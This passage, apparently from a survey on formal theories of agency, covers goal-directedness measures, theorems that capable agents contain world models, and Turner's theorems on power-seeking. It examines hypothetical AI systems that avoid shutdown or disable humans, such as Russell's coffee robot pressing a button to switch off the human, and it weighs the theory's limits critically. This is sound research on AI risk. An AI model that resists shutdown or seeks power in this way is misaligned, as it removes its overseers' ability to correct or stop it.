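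Computation is a further limit. The algorithms don't need an explicit causal model, but they do need to try many policies in the environment, so records of past behaviour aren't enough. CliffWorld has only 40 squares and the experiments ran on a laptop, but MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that large problems may be intractable. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* criticises the most rigorous definitions in general for the same reason.

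### No cheese, a black hole and two mice

The most detailed published criticism of MEG comes from Rajcic and Søgaard. One of their examples is a mouse in a grid with no cheese. All policies are then equally good at getting cheese, so random wandering is optimal, and they conclude that the definition is too permissive unless qualified. But MEG gives this mouse a score of 0, which they acknowledge in a footnote. They reply that 0 is also the highest score available there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That is true only in the sense that none of them provides any evidence of goal-directedness towards it. MEG doesn't rescale scores to treat the highest available one as maximal goal-directedness.

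They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The mouse's choice has some effect on its path, so they think whether the theorem about influence applies depends on how one draws the model. MEG is 0 either way, because when every policy has the same expected utility, the only policy left after step 1 is random guessing.

Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is more serious. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Unknown-utility MEG picks whichever candidate predicts the behaviour best, and the CliffWorld results suggest that this favours narrow goals. With four goal squares, the program was optimal for a reward that treated all four alike, but it scored 18.9 for that reward and 35.4 for the utility function the search found. Finding out whether the program would go to the other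 squares again requires an intervention, such as blocking the nearest ones.

Rajcic and Søgaard then add a second mouse that competes for the same cheese. Each mouse may need to guess what the other will do, including whether it is bluffing. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that modelling this takes game theory, and that the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. One could still compute MEG for one mouse by treating the other's habits as part of the environment. This would measure how well the first mouse does against those habits, but it would leave out any attempt to influence them, such as the shop owner's use of prosecution to deter thieves.

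Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness scores measure how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. MacDermott and colleagues could accept most of this, since they built MEG on Dennett's view and describe the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides. Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to using the measures as tools, as long as people state the assumptions behind them.

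An alternative is to look inside the system. MacDermott and colleagues think this could eventually reveal which variables a network's goals involve, and they hope to apply MEG to a network's internal states. Rajcic and Søgaard are doubtful. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. This classifier did no better than chance. They infer that goals aren't directly encoded, because many different sets of weights can achieve the same goal.

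That inference is too strong. The weights determine everything the network does, so they must contain whatever distinguishes the two tasks. Running each network on examples of both tasks would be a better way to find that difference. The experiment shows that *raw* weights are hard to read. Arghal and colleagues had more success with probes, but those measured a model's activity while it was running.

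Rajcic and Søgaard would rather observe systems in realistic simulations, without first assuming any goals, and look for features such as persistence when conditions change. This would test behaviour in more situations than MEG's current experiments do. But it would face some of the same difficulties, because an observer has to specify what a system is trying to do before judging whether it has persisted.

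## Whether competent behaviour shows a world model inside

MEG measures how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour, so a planner and a lookup table that make the same choices get the same score. Forum writers wanted to know whether behaviour could ever reveal how a system works inside, and in particular whether a system that reliably achieves its goals must contain a model of the world.

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) seems to show that competent behaviour requires a world model, but it proves something weaker. Conant and Ashby claimed that a regulator, a device that keeps a system's outcomes steady, has to be a model of the system if it is as successful and as simple as possible. Their proof shows only that the simplest of the best regulators responds to each state of the system in one fixed way. If one setting of a greenhouse vent keeps the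 temperature steady in all weathers, for example, then leaving it there is a perfect rule, and by their standard that rule is a model of the weather. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), the forum writer John Wentworth called theirs "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper".

Wentworth repaired the theorem by making the regulator act on a summary, and argued that such an information bottleneck can force the use of a model. Suppose Mr Jones studies the weather data each morning and leaves a note for a gardener, who learns only later which of many jobs needs doing. Watering is worthwhile if the chance of rain is below 80 per cent, painting the fence only if it is below 10 per cent, and other jobs have their own cutoffs. With enough different jobs, the shortest note that always leads to the best choice has to give the chance of rain.

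In *Selection Theorems* (2021), Wentworth proposed looking for more results of this kind, which would show what sorts of agent evolution or training tends to produce. Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) and Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) addressed the broader question of whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, a question Altair credits to Garrabrant. That architecture might include a world model and the kind of internal search that Hubinger and colleagues had used as their test for an optimiser. Shah's lookup table for noughts and crosses shows that agent-like behaviour does not always imply such an architecture, so Altair asked under which conditions it does. Altair's team tried to make the problem precise but did not have time to find and prove a theorem.

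Wentworth had come to the subject partly from biology. In the 2022 AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he observed that biologists describe the bacterium *E. coli* as keeping an internal model of its surroundings, although their mathematical models of it are simple dynamical ones.

### Coping with a changed environment

Kenton and colleagues' definition requires an agent to change its policy when the effects of its actions change. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem about what a system must have learned in order to adapt *well* to change.

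Their setting has four parts.

- *The task.* The system makes one decision, which doesn't affect the parts of the environment that matter to its utility. A weather forecaster is in this position.
- *The changes.* An experimenter can alter any environment variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing its value. The experimenter can also hide information from the system, or choose between several changes at random with known probabilities.
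- *The standard.* After every such change, the system's expected utility falls short of the best possible by at most δ. This shortfall is its *regret*. The system knows what has changed but gets no retraining.
- *The stakes.* No single decision is best in every environment.

If δ is 0, anyone who knows the utility function and the system's policy after each change can work out the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence utility. This holds for "almost all" environments, which excludes finely tuned cases, such as those where one variable affects the spread of another but not its average. If δ is small but positive, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and weak arrows may be missing from the graph. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

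### Finding a hidden probability

The proof finds each probability by mixing two environments until the best action switches. In the barometer example, a forecaster calls "storm" or "no storm" and gets a utility of 1 for being right. We want to recover the chance of a storm when someone pushes the needle down, but we can only observe the forecaster's calls.

1. Hide the sky and the instruments from the forecaster, and tell it that someone has pushed the needle down. A good forecaster calls "no storm". One that mistook the barometer for a cause of storms would put the chance at 57 per cent and call "storm".
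2. Find a change that makes the other call best. Forcing a storm will do.
3. Mix the two. With probability *q* someone pushes the needle down, and otherwise someone forces a storm. If *p* is the chance of a storm after a push, "no storm" is right with probability *q*(1 − *p*), and "storm" is right with probability *qp* + (1 − *q*).
4. Raise *q* from 0 until the forecaster switches from "storm" to "no storm". The two calls are equally good when *q* = 1/(2(1 − *p*)), so *p* = 1 − 1/(2*q*). A perfect forecaster switches at *q* = 0.625, which gives *p* = 0.20.

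The same method works for other changes. If "storm" is the better call after the first change, the experimenter mixes in forced calm instead, and *p* = 1/(2*q*).

| First change | Better call | Mixed with | Switch at *q* | Recovered chance of a storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle pushed down | No storm | Forced storm | 0.625 | 0.20 |
| Needle pushed up | No storm | Forced storm | 0.625 | 0.20 |
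| Pressure made low | Storm | Forced calm | 0.625 | 0.80 |
| Pressure made high | No storm | Forced storm | 0.526 | 0.05 |

Moving the needle does not affect the chance of a storm, but changing the pressure does. The forecaster's calls therefore show which variable causes storms, even though the forecaster never states a probability. In larger graphs, the proof starts with the variables that directly affect utility and works backwards, holding all other variables fixed to isolate each arrow.

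A forecaster with a regret of up to 0.04 might switch anywhere between *q* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.65, so the recovered chance would be between 0.17 and 0.23.

The theorem requires that the forecaster would perform well after changes to every relevant variable, including changes nobody can make in practice, such as forcing a storm. Richens and Everitt expect that coping with fewer changes would still reveal some causal knowledge. They also expect the theorem to extend to decisions that affect the environment, but they did not prove this.

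### Pursuing many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The environment is an MDP without rewards, in which the system observes the whole state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the sun, then return to the shade", or a choice between several sequences. Its *depth* is the number of steps. The system has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its probability of achieving the goal is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible.

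Suppose the solar-powered robot's wheels slip one time in four when it tries to move from shade to sun, and we want to recover its 0.75 chance of success. We give it the goal of succeeding either at most *r* times or more than *r* times in its next 20 attempts. Its first action commits it to one of these options. Staying commits it to "at most", and moving commits it to "more than". If *r* is 14, it has a 62 per cent chance of succeeding more than 14 times, so it should move. If *r* is 15, its chance of succeeding more than 15 times is only 41 per cent, so it should stay. The switch at 15 out of 20 suggests a probability of 0.75. Any probability between about 0.72 and 0.77 would produce the same switch, and more attempts would narrow the range.

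For a system that doesn't act at random, the theorem guarantees that the recovered probability P̂ of any transition is close to the true probability P:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.75, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101, the error is at most 0.065. The bound is the same for a failure rate of 0.9 and a depth of 901. Even an unreliable system must therefore have learned a lot about its environment if it can sometimes achieve very long goals. At a depth of 1 the bound sets no limit on the error because, as a second theorem shows, a system that is optimal only for immediate results need not have learned the transition probabilities.

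Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model still had a low average error.

A system needs less causal knowledge to handle varied goals than to handle varied environments. It could achieve every goal in one environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, because either causal direction can predict the same transitions.

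Later work relaxed the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to systems that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and to systems that can't see the whole state. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026), which took the term "selection theorems" from Wentworth, required low regret only on average. Nayebi also found that when a system can't see the whole state, its bets at even odds may not be enough to recover its probabilities. Someone who always bets on a storm at even odds might think the chance is 60 per cent or 90 per cent. Offering the same bet at many different odds solves the problem.

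*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) recovered world models from agents trained without an explicit one. These agents learn *Q-values*, which estimate the total future reward from taking an action in a given state. The robot example shows how Q-values can contain transition probabilities. With a discount rate of 0.9, being in the sun is worth 20, and trying to leave the shade is worth 18.71. If *p* is the probability that the attempt succeeds, 18.71 must equal 1 + 0.9 × (20*p* + 18.71(1 − *p*)), so *p* is 0.75. With more states, one equation has too many unknowns, but Q-values for several goals supply more equations. In experiments with a simulated robot arm, better agents yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between an agent's return and its model's error.

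### What one environment leaves open

These results rely on a system's choices across many goals or environments. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked what an observer can infer from a system's behaviour in one environment. They assumed that the system maximises expected utility according to a causal model that correctly predicts the effects of its decisions there.

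Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The observer knows how often each treatment works and how its success rate relates to blood pressure, which has two levels. The AI then treats a new group of patients, whose blood pressure another drug has fixed at one level. Bellot and colleagues give two models that fit the original data perfectly but make different predictions about the new patients.

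| Situation | First treatment works | Second treatment works |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, either model | 40% | 60% |
| Blood pressure fixed, model A | 20% | 80% |
| Blood pressure fixed, model B | 80% | 40% |

An AI with model A would choose the second treatment, and one with model B would choose the first. The models can differ because only 40 per cent of the original patients had that blood pressure. The second treatment worked for all of them and the first for half, a lead of 20 percentage points across the whole population. The data don't show how the other 60 per cent would respond at that level, and their responses could move the difference by up to 60 points either way. The AI's choice could be predicted from its behaviour only if the known lead were larger than the unknown share.

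Observing the AI in more environments can narrow the range. If the AI knows that something has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision.

This is compatible with the 2024 theorem, which assumes that we know the system's choices after *every* change, including the one that fixes blood pressure. Both results also require information about the goal. Bellot and colleagues show that if the AI has learned a different goal, with no known relation to the measured one, its old behaviour gives no information about its choices in the new environment. An investigator who doesn't know whether a maze network has learned to seek doors or red things therefore can't recover its beliefs just by applying these theorems.

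### A model that nothing consults

Suppose someone lists the robot's choices for the 20-attempt goals in a table. The table has 21 entries, with "move" for *r* from 0 to 14 and "stay" for *r* from 15 to 20. Anyone can estimate the robot's chance of success from this table, but no entry is a probability, and a robot that follows the table never uses one.

The theorems allow for this. Richens and colleagues say theirs proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the system uses it to plan. Richens and Everitt call a robust policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. Bellot and colleagues also make no claim about an AI's actual cognitive architecture. So "contain" in the 2025 title is weaker than it sounds, and the theorem doesn't answer Altair's question about structure.

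A table would be impractical for a general agent, however. Cifuentes points out that the number of goals of depth *n* grows doubly exponentially, so a table covering all of them would soon outgrow any computer. A system of ordinary size has to compress its choices, and one efficient way is to store transition probabilities and plan with them. The need to compress therefore makes a stored model more likely, which is close to Wentworth's bottleneck argument. This reasoning isn't part of the 2025 proof, which sets no limit on the system's size and uses only a small set of goals.

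Nayebi comes closer to a result about internal structure. Suppose two sequences of events end with the same observation, but a storm follows the first 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent of the time. A forecaster whose memory is the same after both will be right half the time on average, when it could have been right 80 per cent of the time. Low regret therefore requires a memory that distinguishes the two sequences. A single stored bit would be enough here, which is much less than a detailed model.

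Others locate the model in the observer's description. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that researchers have built many artificial creatures that perform tasks apparently without a model. They argue that an observer can nevertheless interpret any successful regulator as having one. This resembles the intentional stance. Because the interpretation is available for every successful regulator, having a model in this sense is not evidence of a particular internal design.

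An experimenter can test whether a system uses a stored model by altering what it stores and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 experiment of this kind, in which Li and colleagues studied a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board in the model's internal activity. When they altered it, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike those in its training data. This is good evidence that the model uses a stored board. A world model in Richens and colleagues' sense must also predict how actions change the state. An experimenter could test the robot for this by altering its stored chance of slipping, if it has one, and seeing whether its choices change.

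## Power as average ability to achieve goals

The theorems about world models concern what a capable agent must know. Its behavior seems to depend on its goal, which is often unknown. The last of the five forum disputes was about whether most goals lead an agent to seek power, which would make some of its behavior predictable anyway.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) developed the first formal theory of this question in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes (MDPs) instead of causal influence diagrams. An influence diagram shows which variables matter to a given utility, whereas an MDP lets one keep the world fixed and change the reward function, as a claim about "most goals" requires. The work belongs with the causal definitions because it also aims to replace a disputed word with something people can calculate. An instrumental control incentive gives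 an agent with one particular goal a reason to influence something, while Turner and colleagues looked for reasons that agents with many different goals would share.

### Drives and convergent means

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a lecture transcript, he gives the example of a robot that plays chess. Being turned off would be a very bad outcome by the robot's own standard, because it would play no more games. It would also seek space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal.

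In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some means would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Bostrom thought the word "drive" was misleading, since nobody would say people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, though most do it to stay out of trouble, whatever their other goals.

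Even a modest goal might lead an agent to use a lot of resources. An agent that had to make 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that there really were 32, as long as doing so had no downside for it. But Bostrom allowed that an agent may not bother to gather resources if it lacks the technology to do so easily, or if equally powerful rivals already hold them.

The thesis is hard to test as it stands, because "a wide range" could mean nearly all goals or just a lot of them.

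### The coffee robot

In September 2019, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do. They said that animals have a survival instinct because they evolved, and that AI systems lack one because they didn't.

A forum user copied out the online argument that followed as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In it, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with a very small MDP in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The optimal policy is to press the button, although nobody gave the robot any hatred or survival instinct.

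Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1 per cent chance that the human would switch the robot off before it gets the coffee. Pressing the button is then worth 1, and leaving it alone is worth 0.99. LeCun answered that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards, just as they would to build a car without brakes. If the robot receives a penalty of 10 for harming a human, pressing the button is worth −9. Zador answered that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate. If pressing the button gives the robot a 2 per cent chance of being destroyed before it gets the coffee, pressing is worth 0.98, which is less than leaving the button alone.

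Russell said that pressing the button was still optimal in the MDP he had defined. He added that companies do set the wrong objectives, citing Facebook, which had once maximised clicks and then had to stop. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thought the argument was about whether people can give machines the right values. He thought LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, but Russell would not.

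Each side was right about its own MDP, so the argument couldn't settle which kind of MDP is more common. Turner later made a similar complaint in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*. He thought the participants should have debated how *probable* it is that seeking power is optimal, given a fixed environment and some beliefs about the agent's goal. The 2021 paper cites the debate as an example of the disagreement the paper was meant to clarify.

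### A number for power

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. In an MDP, the value of the best policy from a state measures how well an agent starting there can achieve one goal. Averaging that value over many reward functions gives a rough measure of power, and two corrections turn it into POWER:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V\*(s, γ) − R(s) ].

Here s is the state, γ is the discount rate, R is a reward function and V\* is the highest expected discounted reward that any policy can earn from s under R. E is the average over reward functions drawn from a chosen distribution.

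- *Subtracting R(s)* removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, since it has no control over that.
- *Multiplying by (1 − γ) / γ* turns a total into an average per step. The weights on later rewards, γ + γ² + …, add up to γ / (1 − γ), so without this factor the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

The paper works this out for three states, which we can picture as rooms in a house. Each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.

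- In the *cellar*, a robot can only stay where it is. Its reward at each step averages 1/2.
- In the *study*, it can stay or go next door to the library, and it can stay there too. It will settle in whichever is better, and the larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3.
- In the *hall*, it can stay or step out onto a balcony, but from the balcony it has to come straight back. On the first, third and fifth steps it can have the better of the two places, which averages 2/3. On the second, fourth and sixth steps it is in the hall whatever it chose, which averages 1/2.

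At a discount rate of 0.9, the odd-numbered steps carry about 53 per cent of the weight. The hall's POWER is therefore 0.526 × 2/3 + 0.474 × 1/2, or about 0.59. The formula gives the same answer:

| Starting room | Average of V\* | After subtracting the first reward | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cellar | 5.00 | 4.50 | 0.50 |
| Hall | 5.79 | 5.29 | 0.59 |
| Study | 6.50 | 6.00 | 0.67 |

One action *seeks* more POWER than another if the states it leads to have at least as much POWER on average. An action therefore seeks power only relative to another action, and the agent needn't be thinking about power.

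In simple cases, an older measure called *empowerment* counts how many different states an agent can reach in a fixed number of steps. Turner and colleagues object that someone has to choose the number of steps, and that in some environments the result keeps changing depending on whether that number is odd or even. POWER uses the agent's discount rate instead.

Oddly, POWER counts anyone who can buy a lottery ticket as having the power to win, because some policy picks the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues suggest a variant that replaces the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows, so an agent can gain power just by learning. Suppose a very patient agent could finish in any of five states, but two of them require actions it is unlikely ever to find. With the same random rewards, its POWER under this variant is 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it knows how to reach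 the three easy states, and 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five.

### Counting goals by swapping rewards

POWER depends on which reward functions go into the average. If the only goal is to be in the cellar, the cellar has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues wanted a claim about "most reward functions" that didn't depend on the choice of distribution. They therefore take any reward function, list every permutation of its rewards across the states, and count how many of the resulting functions favor each option.

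Suppose a robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, it stays in the cellar permanently. If it goes right, it can choose to stay in either the study or the library. The robot is so patient that only where it ends up matters. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the three rooms in six ways.

| Cellar | Study | Library | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
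| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |

Right is best in four of the six assignments and left in two, and a swapping argument shows that right can never be best in fewer assignments than left. In any assignment where left is best, swapping the cellar's reward with the study's gives the study the highest reward, so right becomes best. Swapping again restores the original, so two different assignments where left is best can't turn into the same assignment where right is best. Each assignment where left is best can therefore be paired with a different one where right is best. Left's two assignments could equally be paired with the two in which the library is best, which is why right is best more often than left here, instead of equally often.

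The argument also works for the hall and the study, at any discount rate. The robot can do everything with the study and library that it can do with the hall and balcony, and it can also stay in the library. Suppose the balcony has a reward of 1 and everywhere else has 0. At γ = 0.9, starting in the hall is worth 4.74, because the robot can be on the balcony every other step, and starting in the study is worth 0. Now swap the hall's reward with the study's and the balcony's with the library's. Starting in the study is now worth 9, because the robot can stay in the library, and starting in the hall is worth 0. Whenever a reward function favours the hall, the swapped version favours the study by at least as much. The same is true if we make this swap in every reward function in a probability distribution, so the result doesn't require certainty about the goal.

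"Most" has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech. It means that at least as many reward functions count for a claim as against it, leaving out those that are indifferent, so an even split counts as "most". To rule out an even split in every case, the better-placed state must offer an extra option that is the single best for at least one reward function, as staying in the library is.

### What the theorems prove

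Three of the paper's results apply this argument to actions and to final outcomes.

*Proposition 6.9* compares two actions. Suppose that everything an agent could do after the first action has a counterpart after the second. Then, for most reward functions:

1. the second action leads to at least as much POWER, provided that the first can't lead back to the present state;
2. the second action is at least as likely to be optimal, provided that the agent can reach the states beyond either action only by taking one of those actions now.

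In an interview with AXRP, Turner gave the example of someone who wants various things from the shops. They could ring a friend and either ask for a lift or say "get out of my life". They can still walk after either call, but they can also go by car only if they asked for the lift. The proposition holds however much the agent discounts future reward, but it needs an exact match between the two sets of possibilities, which Turner called a delicate requirement.

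*Theorem 6.13* is easier to apply, but it covers only agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future. For such an agent, an outcome is the share of time it spends in each state in the long run, and what happens on the way makes no difference. Suppose that one set of outcomes contains a copy of another, and that the agent's other worthwhile outcomes visit none of the same states. Then, for most reward functions, the larger set is at least as likely to contain an optimal outcome. The fork is an example, with one outcome on the left and two on the right.

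*Corollary 6.14* applies this to a single state where the agent can stay forever. If at least one other such state exists, then for most reward functions the agent does at least as well by ending up somewhere other than the first state.

### Shutdown and Pac-Man

Designers often model shutdown as a *terminal state*, which an agent can never leave. The corollary implies that patient agents tend to end up in some other state, which requires never entering shutdown. Suppose a robot can either stay permanently in one of nine rooms or be switched off. If the ten options have different rewards, being off is best in one-tenth of the permutations of those rewards.

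The corollary also applies, more weakly, to idling in the middle of a particular room. The robot will tend not to stay in that spot forever, though it may well pass through.

In the video game Pac-Man, ghosts chase the player through a maze. Turner and colleagues describe a position in which going left means being caught at once, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible outcomes. They keep the game's rules but drop its score, so the reward function could be anything. Turner explained on AXRP that if some reward function makes dying to this ghost the best ending, swapping that ending's reward with the one for dying on level 53 produces a reward function that favours staying alive for now. A patient player will therefore tend to avoid the ghost, even though most of these reward functions are nothing like the real score.

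This depends on what the final screen shows. Turner and colleagues assume that it displays the maze as it was when the game ended, so different games end in different states. Daniel Filan, who was interviewing Turner, asked what would happen if every game ended on the same blank screen. Turner accepted that very patient players would then not necessarily tend to stay alive. Filan said this wasn't how he expected smart agents to behave. Turner agreed, and suggested looking instead at agents that care a great deal about the future but still prefer rewards sooner.

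The count in the robot example depends just as much on how its world is divided into states. If the only states are "on" and "off", as many goals favor one as the other. The causal definition of an agent depends on the choice of variables in much the same way. An analyst can defend the finer description by saying that people have different goals about which room a robot is in, but that claim doesn't follow from the theorem.

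The corollary may also fail to apply when the game involves randomness. A forum commenter imagined a version in which one ghost always moves at random. Because the screen shows where the ghosts are, no policy could guarantee a particular final screen, so the corollary would not apply. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make the theorem's conditions hard to meet. Turner told AXRP that he expected a slightly weaker result to hold when the match between outcomes is nearly exact, but the paper leaves this for future work.

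### When power is a detour

In some situations, agents usually don't take the action that gives them more POWER, although the paper's title is easy to read as meaning that they do. In Turner's example, someone can teleport anywhere on earth except one place, and can spend an extra step on an upgrade that lets them reach that place too. The upgrade gives them more POWER, but people who want to be anywhere else will skip it and go straight there.

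The paper has a small example with the same feature. One route keeps three final outcomes open, and the other keeps only two of them. With random rewards and a very patient agent, the first route leads to a POWER of 3/4 and the second to 2/3. But the first route is optimal for only a third of goals, because it delays the two outcomes that both routes share. POWER averages over goals, so a large gain for a few goals can outweigh a small loss for the rest, whereas the share of goals for which a route is optimal doesn't depend on the size of those gains and losses.

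Turner had hoped for a more general link, but in *2019 Review Rewrite*, a notice about a revised forum post, he wrote that "the relationship just isn't true in general". The revised post gives sufficient, but not necessary, conditions under which seeking power is more likely to be optimal.

A forum commenter gave another example, in which a car drives down a one-way street with five parking spaces in a row. The last space is equivalent to shutdown. At each space the car can stay or drive on, but it can't go back. The table assumes a very patient driver and random rewards.

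| Space | POWER of being there | Goals for which driving on is best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/6 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 (shutdown) | 1/2 | None |

Driving on always gives up an option, yet from the first three spaces it is the best choice for most goals. Turner replied that the theorem is about where the car ends up. For four-fifths of goals, the car stops before the last space and so avoids shutdown, as the corollary implies. Both were right, but at the first space the car would usually drive on, which is the opposite of seeking power.

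The two ideas do go together at a proper fork, where each branch leads to a separate set of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common wherever actions are irreversible. Survival is the clearest case, since an agent switched off can't reach any of the outcomes open to one still running.

### The vase

The longest forum dispute about the paper was over an example of a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. A draft gave this as an application of Proposition 6.9, on the grounds that optimal policies would tend to avoid breaking the vase because that would reduce the robot's options.

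A commenter called this a counterexample to the paper's claim. A robot whose reward doesn't depend on the vase has no reason to steer around it. For every reward function that favours an intact vase, another favours a broken one, which we can find by swapping "intact" and "broken" in the description of every state. The robots whose reward does depend on the vase should therefore be split evenly between those that favour it intact and those that favour it broken.

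Turner answered that the two sides aren't symmetrical, because a robot can leave the vase alone now and break it later, but can't put it back together once it's broken. He conceded that he had stated the claim too loosely. He had meant that most optimal policies won't break the vase *immediately*, though they might eventually. The paper's sentence now includes the word "immediately".

A small example shows how far each of them was right. Suppose the robot passes the vase twice, once on its way to the middle of the room and again on its way to the far end, where it stays for good. It can knock the vase over on either pass without slowing down. Four states matter: the middle with the vase intact or broken, and the far end with the vase intact or broken. Four different rewards can be assigned to these states in 24 ways. Because the robot is very patient, the rewards at the far end determine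 whether it breaks the vase, and the rewards in the middle only affect when.

| What is optimal | Permutations |
|---|---|
| Never break the vase | 12 |
| Break it on the second pass | 6 |
| Break it on the first pass | 6 |

The commenter is right about the even split, because half of the reward functions favour breaking the vase eventually. But only a quarter favour breaking it at the first opportunity, so Turner's narrower claim is also true. That claim depends on the robot being able to break the vase later without stopping or turning back. Otherwise, patient robots whose reward functions favour breaking it would do so straight away, and the advantage would disappear.

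The commenter was also right that a robot indifferent to the vase may well break it by accident, even though such a robot isn't counted for or against the claim that optimal policies "tend to avoid" breaking it. The vase's owner would worry mainly about such accidents. The exchange didn't end in agreement. The commenter kept asking for a reasonably simple description of the environments the theorems apply to, and Turner accepted that the paper needed a clearer one.

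### What the count assumes

The proofs cover environments with finitely many states, all of which the agent can see, and they concern optimal policies. Turner and colleagues point out that most real tasks are only partly observable and that trained systems are rarely optimal. They expect their main conclusions to generalise, but say that they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. Turner told AXRP that the paper alone shouldn't be a significant update about the risk from real AI. (Later work replaced optimality with retargetability, Turner came to call the forum version, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, "practically irrelevant to alignment", and philosophers raised objections of their own.)

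The theorems also don't show that agents will take power from anyone. The MDP contains one agent, and any people in it are part of the environment. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet understand formally when seeking POWER disempowers other agents. Turner described preliminary work on games such as chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss but the players' combined power isn't fixed. Two bad players both have the power to win, because each could beat the other by playing well enough. As they improve, their combined power falls, until neither can do any better against the other.

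A more basic assumption is that every permutation counts equally, but designers don't choose rewards at random. At the fork, two of the six permutations send the robot to the cellar, and an engineer who wanted it there would use one of those two. LeCun's remark about brakes applies here, and the theorem doesn't refute it. Turner and colleagues grant that designers try to specify good reward functions, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That is plausible, but counting permutations can't establish how hard the engineering is.

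The result also depends on rewarding states of the world. Suppose that after the fork the robot presses a red or a blue button. On the right, the red button takes it to the study and the blue one to the library. In the cellar, the buttons do nothing. If goals are about where the robot ends up, there are three outcomes, and going right leads to two of them. But if goals can be about the whole history of what the robot did and saw, there are four outcomes, because pressing red in the cellar counts as different from pressing blue. Each direction then leads to two outcomes, so as many goals favour one direction as the other. Turner told AXRP he had shown more generally that in environments without randomness, when goals are about whole histories, as many of them favour one action as another in every situation.

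This supports Shah's side of the old argument about coherence. Reaching Omohundro's and Bostrom's conclusion by counting requires first arguing that AI systems will have goals about the state of the world.

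## How far the power theorems reach trained AI systems

Turner and colleagues' theory covered optimal policies, and they left the policies that real systems learn for later work. A year later, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli tried to extend the theory to those policies and found that the argument did not depend on optimal choice.

### Rules that a swap can redirect

A robot at the fork can go left to the cellar or right to the study and library. If it would go left, swapping the cellar's reward with the study's makes it go right. The counting argument requires only that the swap redirects the robot, and a swap can redirect many robots that don't pick the best room.

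Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, turn this into a definition. Let θ be a setting that steers a decision procedure, such as a reward function, and let p(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure brings about an outcome in the set A. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if one way of rearranging the entries of θ, written φ, always tips the balance:

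whenever p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), p(A | φθ) < p(B | φθ).

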